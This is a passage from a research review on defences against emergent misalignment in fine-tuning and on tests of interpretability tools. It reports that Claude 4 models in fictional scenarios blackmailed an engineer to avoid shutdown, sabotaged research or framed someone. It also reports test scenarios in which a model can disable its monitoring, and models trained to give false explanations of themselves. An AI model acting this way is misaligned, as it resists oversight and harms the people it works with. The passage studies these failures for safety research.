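| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | – | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 96.6 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
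| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 94.3 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 91.5 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 87.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 42.4 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 2.0 | 36.0 | 17.8 |

Preventive steering, one of the two methods that use activations, reduced general misalignment most. Interleaving 270 random examples achieved nine-tenths of that reduction, and selecting the examples closed most of the remaining gap. LDIFS, the other method that uses activations, had almost no effect. It may have been too weak, since Kaczér and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 and all gave about the same results as ordinary fine-tuning.

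### What each defence cost

Steering and the KL penalty both kept the model from learning much of the narrow task. Steering cut the rate of harmful answers from 22.7% to 3.9% on legal questions and from 51.7% to 29.7% on medical questions, but the model still learned to write insecure code (51.3% with steering, 51.6% without). A provider might welcome the loss of bad legal advice, but strong steering also suppressed a harmless behavior in Grant and colleagues' experiment with capital letters. With interleaving, the model still learned the narrow task on all four datasets.

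Interleaving did worse on coherence. With random examples, the share of incoherent answers was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Selecting the examples lowered it by less than five percentage points, while steering lowered it by 14. The original model gave incoherent answers only 1.1% of the time, so most of the increase from fine-tuning remained even with selected examples.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the defences interfere with harmless learning. For the first test, they invented an arithmetic in which the operators change meaning. If plus and times trade places, for example, $(4+2)\times(4\div 2)-2$ means $(4\times 2)+(4\div 2)-2$ in ordinary notation, which equals 8. The second test asks questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third uses reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on school mathematics problems. The model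 writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. The table gives accuracy in percent. The arithmetic figures are averages over the three versions with altered operators. A dash means that Kaczér and colleagues report no result.

| Training | Altered arithmetic | Faroese questions | Mathematics, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.33 |
| No defence | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.66 |
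| Preventive steering, $\alpha = 5$ | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.33 |
| KL penalty | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.66 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.00 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.30 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 35.7 | 40.3 | – |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic at all. The task requires answers that the original model gives almost no probability, and the penalty discourages the fine-tuned model from making them likely. On arithmetic with the usual operators, the model scored higher with the penalty (48.2%) than without it (37.0%). The penalty also didn't stop the model from learning Faroese, although the original model had scored zero on both Faroese and the altered arithmetic, so it is hard to say how often the penalty would hurt a real customer.

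In the reinforcement learning test, steering at $\alpha = 1$ left accuracy at 66.00%, no better than before training, and steering at $\alpha = 5$ reduced it to 38.33%. These are averages over three runs and 100 problems. In an appendix test on all 1,319 problems, training without steering raised accuracy from 64% to 94%, but accuracy again collapsed with steering. The likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and the added vector makes so many of them wrong that few correct ones are left to learn from. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this problem because the dataset supplies the answers. The malicious character alone does not explain the damage, because accuracy was still 91.00% with the prompt asking for an evil assistant.

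Steering improved the Faroese results, and five repeated runs confirmed this, averaging 48.9% compared with 40.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. An "evil" direction has no obvious connection to Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may act as a regularizer, as bad guidance did in the experiments on visual question answering. Adding a random vector of the same length would have tested this for both Faroese and misalignment, but none of the defences they compared uses one.

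### How firm the ranking is

Kaczér and colleagues chose the settings using the test questions. Their tuning appendix reports each setting's results on the same general evaluation as the final comparison, and nearly all the chosen rows reappear unchanged in that comparison. In domain generalization this would count as oracle selection. This selection cannot explain a fall from 18.8% to about 1%, and each method had only four or five candidate settings, so no method had many more chances than another. But it makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

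The differences also depend on how the researchers weighed the goals. They limited interleaving to 5% extra data to keep overhead low. With 50% extra data, random examples reduced general misalignment by an average of 97.1% and selected ones by 98.0%, both slightly more than steering did. The random examples raised the share of incoherent answers to 26.4%, while the selected ones kept it at 13.4%. For steering, the researchers chose $\alpha = 5$, the strongest setting reported. On the medical data, $\alpha = 1.5$ would have given nearly the same general misalignment as selected interleaving (1.46% and 1.48%), almost as much narrow learning and far fewer incoherent answers. On the legal data, no strength worked as well. Even $\alpha = 1$ reduced narrow learning by 40%, and it reduced general misalignment by only 63%.

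Each score in the main comparison comes from a single run. One hint of how much the scores vary is that the appendix and the main results list different general misalignment rates for the KL penalty on the legal data, 2.96% and 2.21%. These are reductions of 88.3% and 91.3% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The three-point gap is larger than the 2.3-point difference between the averages for steering and selected interleaving, although averaging over four datasets should cancel some of the noise. The general evaluation also contains only eight distinct questions, so collecting more answers to each would not show how the methods do on other questions.

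The judge is another source of error. Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the answers with GPT-4o, a larger model, and found that the methods kept the same ranking but their scores could shift. This is better evidence against a quirk of one judge than against a bias that related models share. Building the steering vector also relies on a model's judgement of evil, so the method and its test may miss the same things.

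The larger Qwen2.5-32B provides a fairer test in one respect, because Kaczér and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the smaller model. Steering clearly reduced general misalignment the most, by an average of 98.4%, followed by the KL penalty at 92.9%, selected interleaving at 86.5%, random interleaving at 81.9% and inoculation prompting at 79.6%. Steering also blocked far more of the narrow behaviour being taught, and the share of harmful answers to medical questions fell from 64.3% to 3.2%.

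A simple variant of interleaving worked well on this model. It uses random prompts from the same public dataset, with answers written by the original model. With 5% extra data, it reduced general misalignment by 86.4%, as much as the selected examples did, and kept nearly all the narrow learning. Only 1.8% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 7.7% for both the selected examples and ordinary fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues recommend interleaving selected examples as the best method overall, but their results suggest that a developer of a larger model could skip the selection, which requires training misaligned models.

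### Choosing preference data by what it activates

The datasets in these experiments are harmful by design. Goodfire has tested interpretability methods on data that developers intended to be good. It used the preference data for Olmo, a family of language models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes the pairs of accepted and rejected answers, the training recipe and intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers can change part of the data, repeat the training and compare the result with the official model.

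Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a fault that OLMo 2 7B developed during preference training. Before this training, the model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request for false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words". Afterward, it often complied. To find the training pairs responsible, the researchers took prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently and subtracted the average activations for the old answer from those for the new one. They averaged this difference over 150 prompts to get a direction for the fault. They then computed a similar difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the direction.

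Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. This was a larger reduction than either of two rival rankings produced, one by a language model that scored the answers' toxicity and one by a gradient-based method. When the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried, however, both rivals did better than the activation-based ranking. The test prompts came from real conversations, whereas a language model had written the prompts used to define the direction, so the ranking carried over to at least somewhat different requests.

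Goodfire estimates that once the direction exists, ranking the data costs about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. Finding the direction was more expensive. The researchers generated 8,000 candidate prompts and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without the format instruction, from both checkpoints. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers. At the $500 ranking's price per answer, the scoring alone would have cost about $2,000. A developer who needs to trace only one fault might therefore find it cheaper to have a language model read the training data.

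Two further changes worked better than removing pairs. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84% without that loss. Researchers had used the activations to identify the four models, but removing their data required only a label for the source of each example, the same kind of information as a domain label.

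### Predicting and reshaping what a model learns

A developer can use that method only after training has produced a fault. Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict faults before training, using Dolci, a later Olmo dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs. They used an SAE to find groups of features that were more active in accepted answers than in rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen them. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much feature groups changed during training ($R^2 = 0.9$), and 58% when they were tied to a particular kind of prompt. Both changes were measured on prompts from Dolci, so these figures don't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

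The search found faults that few people would think to test for. After preference training, the model praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, and it answered sensitive questions with more web links, almost all of them invented.

To remove such faults, Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result. If training maximizes a reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, the best possible model is

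$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Suppose the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as accuracy and bold type. The exponential then splits into a product with one factor for each concept, and subtracting the score for bold type from the reward cancels that factor and leaves the others alone. Steering, inoculation prompting and filtering the data are, on this account, other ways to cancel the same factor. The argument assumes that the concepts are statistically independent.

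Researchers tested the assumption on formatting, where a text search can count the results exactly. Training against one element, such as bold type, also reduced others, such as tables and emojis, because the elements tend to occur together. SAE features confined the effect to the intended element better than other tools did, but removed less of that element. The same text search could also choose which tokens to leave out of training, so it is the natural baseline for any method that chooses them by reading activations.

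Preference training on Dolci also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent this in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Subtracting a concept score from the reward worked most consistently and preserved much of the gain in general ability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and they dropped it from the comparison.

The researchers first steered the model while it trained on the accepted answers, with disappointing results. When they later added the refusal direction to the trained model, it had less effect than before, even after they recomputed the direction. The model had apparently adapted to the steering. Steering on the rejected answers instead, to explain away the refusals among them, worked better. Preventive steering had appeared to work very well against emergent misalignment, but that success does not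 guarantee success on ordinary preference data.

The faults tied to particular kinds of prompt proved harder to remove, and the tools were better at finding them than at removing them. Bhalla and colleagues targeted four, including the flattery about physics and the invented links, and report the best of their methods for each. All four faults decreased on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary that also advertises the company's software, acknowledges that even the invented links remained more common than before preference training.

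### Training on a model's answers about itself

The simple defences are also still improving. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), Tagade, Zhou and colleagues tested a new kind of interleaving, in which the added examples are the model's answers to questions about itself. They had noticed that emergent misalignment often disrupts what a model says about its identity. When they asked "Who are you?" a hundred times, most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer.

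In one trial, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences and measured misalignment by averaging four tests: a truthfulness test, Betley and colleagues' general questions, and two scenarios in which the model can disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. Interleaving self-reports reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting or interleaving ordinary examples did. The researchers did not include preventive steering in the comparison, which requires access to activations that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide.

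The self-reports may have helped because they are text that the model itself would write, rather than because of their subject. In Kaczér and colleagues' larger model, answers written by the original model protected coherence far better than other ordinary examples did. Interleaving GPT-4.1's own answers on unrelated subjects would distinguish between the two explanations. The method also requires more training, since the self-reports add 50% more data at the highest proportion.

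Inoculation prompting and self-reports improved results on different tests, and using both worked better than using either alone. The combination also reduced a side effect of inoculation, in which a model may behave well under its normal system prompt but badly under one that resembles the inoculation prompt. Tagade and colleagues tested for this with eight system prompts, including "You don't have to follow any rules." An evaluation that uses only the default prompt, as is common, would miss it. The combination also weakened the narrow lesson, with the model learning fewer of the unpopular preferences as the share of self-reports rose.

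In other experiments, Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned models in two stages and included the kind of control that exposed the visual question answering methods. They trained models on 2,000 pairs of summaries of news articles to recognise their own. When they gave a misaligned GPT-4.1 this training, its average misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions lowered it to the same range, so the content of the follow-up training hardly mattered for that model.

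The content of the extra training data mattered more when that training came first. In GPT-4.1, training in self-recognition before the harmful data reduced misalignment on all four tests, which none of the other data did. Qwen2.5-32B became more misaligned after training on risky financial advice if it had first trained on correct financial advice. Tagade and colleagues also trained two open models on the same pairs of summaries with random labels, which made misalignment worse whether this training came before or after the harmful data. The format of the task therefore cannot explain why the correct labels helped. However, random labels may themselves do harm, which would make them a less neutral control than a shuffled map of human gaze.

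Interventions based on self-knowledge helped less in GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, where the model still described itself correctly, than in other settings. The main comparison of interleaving methods covers only one model and one harmful dataset, so a developer cannot yet assume that self-reports generally work better than ordinary examples.

An even simpler change helped in Qwen2.5-32B, whose software inserts a default system prompt beginning "You are Qwen" whenever the training data contain none. Tagade and colleagues removed this prompt during fine-tuning and found less misalignment on all three harmful datasets they tried. For risky financial advice, misalignment fell by more than half. If they restored the prompt for the test, part of the improvement may come from the mismatch between training and test, and the misalignment could return when a user runs the model without the prompt.

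## Tests of interpretability tools against simple alternatives

Guided fine-tuning can fail because the training step is badly designed or because the interpretability tool guiding it gives a poor reading of the model. Several research teams have examined the second possibility by testing such tools outside training. They compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar tools with simple methods for steering a model or detecting a concept. SAEs did poorly in three of these comparisons in early 2025.

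### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of making a language model bring a given concept into its answers. The model might receive the instruction to write a poem, for example, and the method has to make the poem about baseball. A second language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

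$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero. A method therefore gets no credit for pushing so hard that the model repeats "baseball" and forgets the poem.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored an average of 0.894 out of 2. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. Adding a difference-in-means direction to the activations scored 0.239, and steering with an SAE feature scored 0.165. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference in means is a closer comparison for the SAE because both methods edit activations, and the gap of 0.074 between them is small on this scale. Difference in means also uses labelled examples of the concept, which the SAE does not need to learn its features.

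In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe CLaS-Bench, which tests how well a method can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the model's ordinary activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

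### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench had underrated SAEs. AxBench used features with labels from Neuronpedia, a public site where many SAE features have descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used data to choose and label features. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features that were active mainly in posts with a particular user-assigned tag, such as "baseball". They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and used the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each feature, they chose one of 20 steering strengths and scored it on answers not used to make that choice.

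The scoring formula stayed the same, and on several forums the SAE features now scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature and present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues report that AxBench chose the strength for each concept, so this probably explains little of the improvement. The choice of features explains more. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, while the selected features did better even with their old labels.

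Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which had tested it on different concepts, and did not train it on the new ones. When they reran prompting with the new labels, its score rose too, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than many Neuronpedia descriptions. LoRA's score might also have risen with training on the new concepts. The result shows that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench's average suggests, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA under equal conditions.

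The two studies also address different questions. AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well each method can produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen search for concepts that an SAE happens to represent well. A developer who wants to stop a model from flattering users needs a method that works on flattery, even if the SAE represents another concept, such as baseball, better.

### Detecting a concept

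A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The baseline probes applied five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

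They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered this practitioner's average test score. It also did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels, they could no longer use validation data to pick the best method, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

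An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It combined features from every token in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni's group tried the same approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use every token too, with a learned weight for each, and the share fell to 8.7%. As in DomainBed, much of a reported advantage disappeared once the baseline received equal care. Kantamneni and Engels had titled an early blog post about the project "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and added a note that the results were "now substantially more negative".

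On eight of the datasets, the researchers tested probes under a distribution shift, such as translating the test sentences into another language. SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression. One feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). Its AUC on French text was 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The researchers also asked a language model to pick out features that looked spurious. Removing these raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. The greater problem was that features responded to a narrower range of text than their descriptions suggested.

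SAEs had one notable success, which was exposing wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the sentences in question were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, the feature agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, presumably because the SAE had not learned from the faulty labels. However, logistic regression could also reveal that labels were wrong, and the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set.

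Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. It tested probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Probes on SAE features did worse than an ordinary linear probe, and the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. In an online exchange about the report, a team member described the task as a case study for the broader claims that SAEs represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. A critic disagreed that sparse probing tests those claims. The team member still considered SAEs promising for finding concepts nobody has thought to look for, which a test with a known target cannot measure.

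### Checks on the scores themselves

Some measures of SAE quality give good scores even when there is little to find. In an experiment cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In several settings, the features' average interpretability scores were about as high as those of features from trained models. A random network still carries information about which words are in its input, so a feature may be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check, randomizing parts of the SAE instead.

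*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. One of them, spurious correlation removal, resembles what guided fine-tuning is supposed to do. It takes a probe trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are male, switches off the SAE features most associated with gender, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. With ten features switched off, a standard setting, the score fell with more training for two of the four SAEs Chanin followed. On artificial data, where he knew the true features, worse SAEs got better scores when he switched off many features at once.

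Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether switching off features for one class leaves other classes alone, was also unreliable. At one common setting the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores had to differ by 0.083 before a single comparison could distinguish the difference from noise. Chanin recommends against using either measure. The most reliable measure used the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, where differences of about 0.01 were meaningful. Even that measure did not reliably separate similar SAEs, so a claim that a new kind of SAE is better for guiding fine-tuning needs evidence from the fine-tuned models.

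Two SAEs can also score similarly but contain different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations and compared their features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder direction (which detects the feature) and its decoder direction (which writes it back into the activations) both matched those of the same reference feature, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the proportion of shared features rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations about as well as the reference SAE.

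A weaker match between features can be meaningless. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the small SAE responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. More data will not remove all such differences, because Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carried little predictive information and formed groups that together spanned much the same directions each time. Penalizing a whole group of related features may therefore be more repeatable than penalizing one.

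### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can accurately read a concept from activations that have no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose two numbers in the activations, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and the model's answer depends only on $a$. The probe $(a+b)/2$ is always right. Setting either number to zero halves the probe's reading, but only setting $a$ to zero affects the answer. Because $a$ and $b$ agree on every ordinary example, no number of such examples can show which one the model uses. Finding out requires an intervention, such as setting one of them to zero.

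In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a known direction that separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligned with this direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

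Switching off 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and switching off 54 changed 27%. Switching off 16 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and switching off 16 random ones changed 1%. The difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of answers, so the direction mattered, but a feature's alignment with it was a poor guide to the feature's importance. These results come from a single layer of one model.

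The intervention also did not make the model honest. In one run of 800 answers, 90 changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. An intervention that works can also mislead researchers about how the model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, found by Makelov and colleagues, in which editing a direction changed the answer through a pathway that the model did not normally use.

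### Predicting a model with a known rule

Interpretability researchers often test their tools on a "model organism", a model they have trained to have a particular hidden behaviour. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues published *Pando*, a benchmark of 720 model organisms, in April 2026. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a secret rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to work out the rule. The table shows the percentage of further decisions that GPT-5.1's proposed rule predicted correctly.

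| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

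When the model explained itself truthfully, the best method was to ask it. When it didn't, only simple gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of them, helped. SAE features mostly indicated which facts were in the text, not which ones the secret rule used. In the car task, whether the rule used a fact explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores for the facts, but about 2% or less of the variation in the SAE methods' scores.

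The last row of the table weakens even the gradient result. It comes from a program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote, without using GPT-5.1 or the model's activations. When explanations were false, the program came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Although it was built for rules that are decision trees, and an investigator of a real model would not know the rule's form, better use of the same ten examples helped nearly as much as access to the model's internals.

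How researchers create a model organism also affects how readable it is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Another 96 models learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

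The researchers then tried to discover the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in imitators. They identified it only 10.8% of the time in models that had learned it from examples mixed into otherwise normal preference training, the most realistic of the seven training methods. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

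No simple rule predicted which models would be readable. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the quirk's training data made the oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and about as accurate in four. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this for only one quirk. The models have about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

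### Which failures would carry over to fine-tuning

Poor steering results in AxBench are weak evidence against steering during training. AxBench penalizes a method for making the model less fluent, but that damage matters little when the dataset supplies the text and the steering stops before anyone uses the model. In the trials by Kaczér and colleagues, preventive steering worked far better than a prompt, the reverse of the ranking in AxBench. The AxBench result matters more for reinforcement learning, where the steered model writes its own answers.

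The probing results are most relevant to filtering. If logistic regression detects a concept as well as an SAE does, it can also be used to choose which training examples to drop. A filter has to work only on the training data, so failures on new kinds of input matter less for it than for a penalty that is supposed to remove a concept everywhere. For example, a model penalized on the English "living room" feature could still keep whatever it has learned about the same concept in French.

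Training against a probe could widen the gap between the probe's reading and the model's behaviour. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a penalty on the probe's reading $(a+b)/2$ falls to zero if the model learns to set $b = -a$. The answer still depends on $a$, so the behaviour remains but the probe no longer detects it. Tiwari and colleagues did not train against their probe, so their experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. Filtering avoids the problem because dropping an example removes its influence whether or not the model uses the direction that flagged it.

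The poor results on hidden rules and quirks apply mainly to developers who don't know what is wrong with their data. A developer who wants to prevent a known trait can compute its direction from examples. But most trials of guided fine-tuning create the unwanted trait with a narrow set of bad examples. Szablewski and colleagues found that a quirk was often harder to read when it was blended into normal preference data. A method that works on a model trained only on bad medical advice may therefore have had an unusually easy direction to find.

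## Baselines, selection rules and held-out shifts for interpretability-guided fine-tuning

Domain generalization methods had to work out from the training data which features would become unreliable, and most of them failed. In interpretability-guided fine-tuning, the developer usually names the unwanted feature. This is a large advantage, but it also means the developer can use knowledge of the test to choose that feature.

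### Does the old record apply?

Invariant risk minimization needed more training domains than there were unstable features, but a developer who already has a direction for malice needs no extra domains to learn that malice is unwanted. In this respect, the direction is like a group label. Group labels raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, while the best method in DomainBed, where methods had only domain labels, gained about one point on average. Early results also look much stronger than DomainBed's. In the trial by Kaczér and colleagues, preventive steering cut emergent misalignment by 97%.

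Directions are only partly like group labels. A group label marks real examples, including those where the shortcut fails, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. A dataset in which every answer is bad medical advice has no such exceptions, so the direction has to supply all the information about what to avoid, and that information will be wrong if the model is misinterpreted. Once researchers had group labels, balancing the data did about as well as the special objectives. Similarly, a developer who can name a trait can put the name in a prompt or give it to a language model that filters the training data, so using activations has to add something beyond these simpler methods.

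One reason to apply the record of out-of-distribution methods here is that somebody chooses the direction. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice, reads its answers to the usual eight questions and finds them malicious. She builds an "evil" direction, raises its strength until the malice disappears from those answers, and reports the improvement. This is oracle selection, even if she never trains on a test question, because she used the test answers to choose the direction and its strength. The equivalent on Colored MNIST would be to look at the test domain, notice that the colours have reversed and tell the method to ignore colour.

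Seven candidate traits, 28 layers and five strengths also give 980 combinations to choose from. If all were equally good and their scores independent, the best score would exceed the true value by about 3.2 standard deviations through luck alone, compared with 1.9 for DomainBed's 20 trials. Neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, so the real excess would be smaller, but few researchers report how many combinations they tried.

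Researchers can legitimately use what they know about a failure if they learned it from somewhere other than the test. They knew about the negation words in MultiNLI before they trained anything, and providers now know that narrow fine-tuning can make a model malicious. A provider could reasonably add the "evil" direction to every customer's training run as a precaution, and a good result would show that the method prevents a known failure. To show that the method also helps against unknown failures, researchers would have to choose the direction before seeing the failure. The record of earlier out-of-distribution methods is mostly about unknown failures, so it gives little reason to expect guided methods to fail on known ones, but it does give good reasons to test them strictly.

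### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in safety training at the AI company Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train the model on generated transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. About 10,000 such transcripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

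The improvement did not carry over to Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but does not greatly reduce it.

A dataset that looked much less like the tests worked better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant is never tempted to do anything itself. Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated audit. The audit is better evidence than the three tests, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and apparently compared them on those tests, which may have slightly inflated the best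 version's scores.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

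None of these methods uses activations, but a direction built from transcripts of the test scenarios could fail in the same way as the near-copies, by removing only the behaviour that the test measures. The advice data are a strong baseline, and any guided method should be compared with them.

### Baselines

Plain fine-tuning should get as many tuning trials as the guided method, and those trials should include shorter training and lower learning rates. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that these two changes can prevent much of the emergent misalignment while keeping most of the task performance. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and tested checkpoints throughout the 40 training steps. Emergent misalignment appeared in seven of the runs. In those seven, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by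 the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose checkpoints outsiders can't inspect, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

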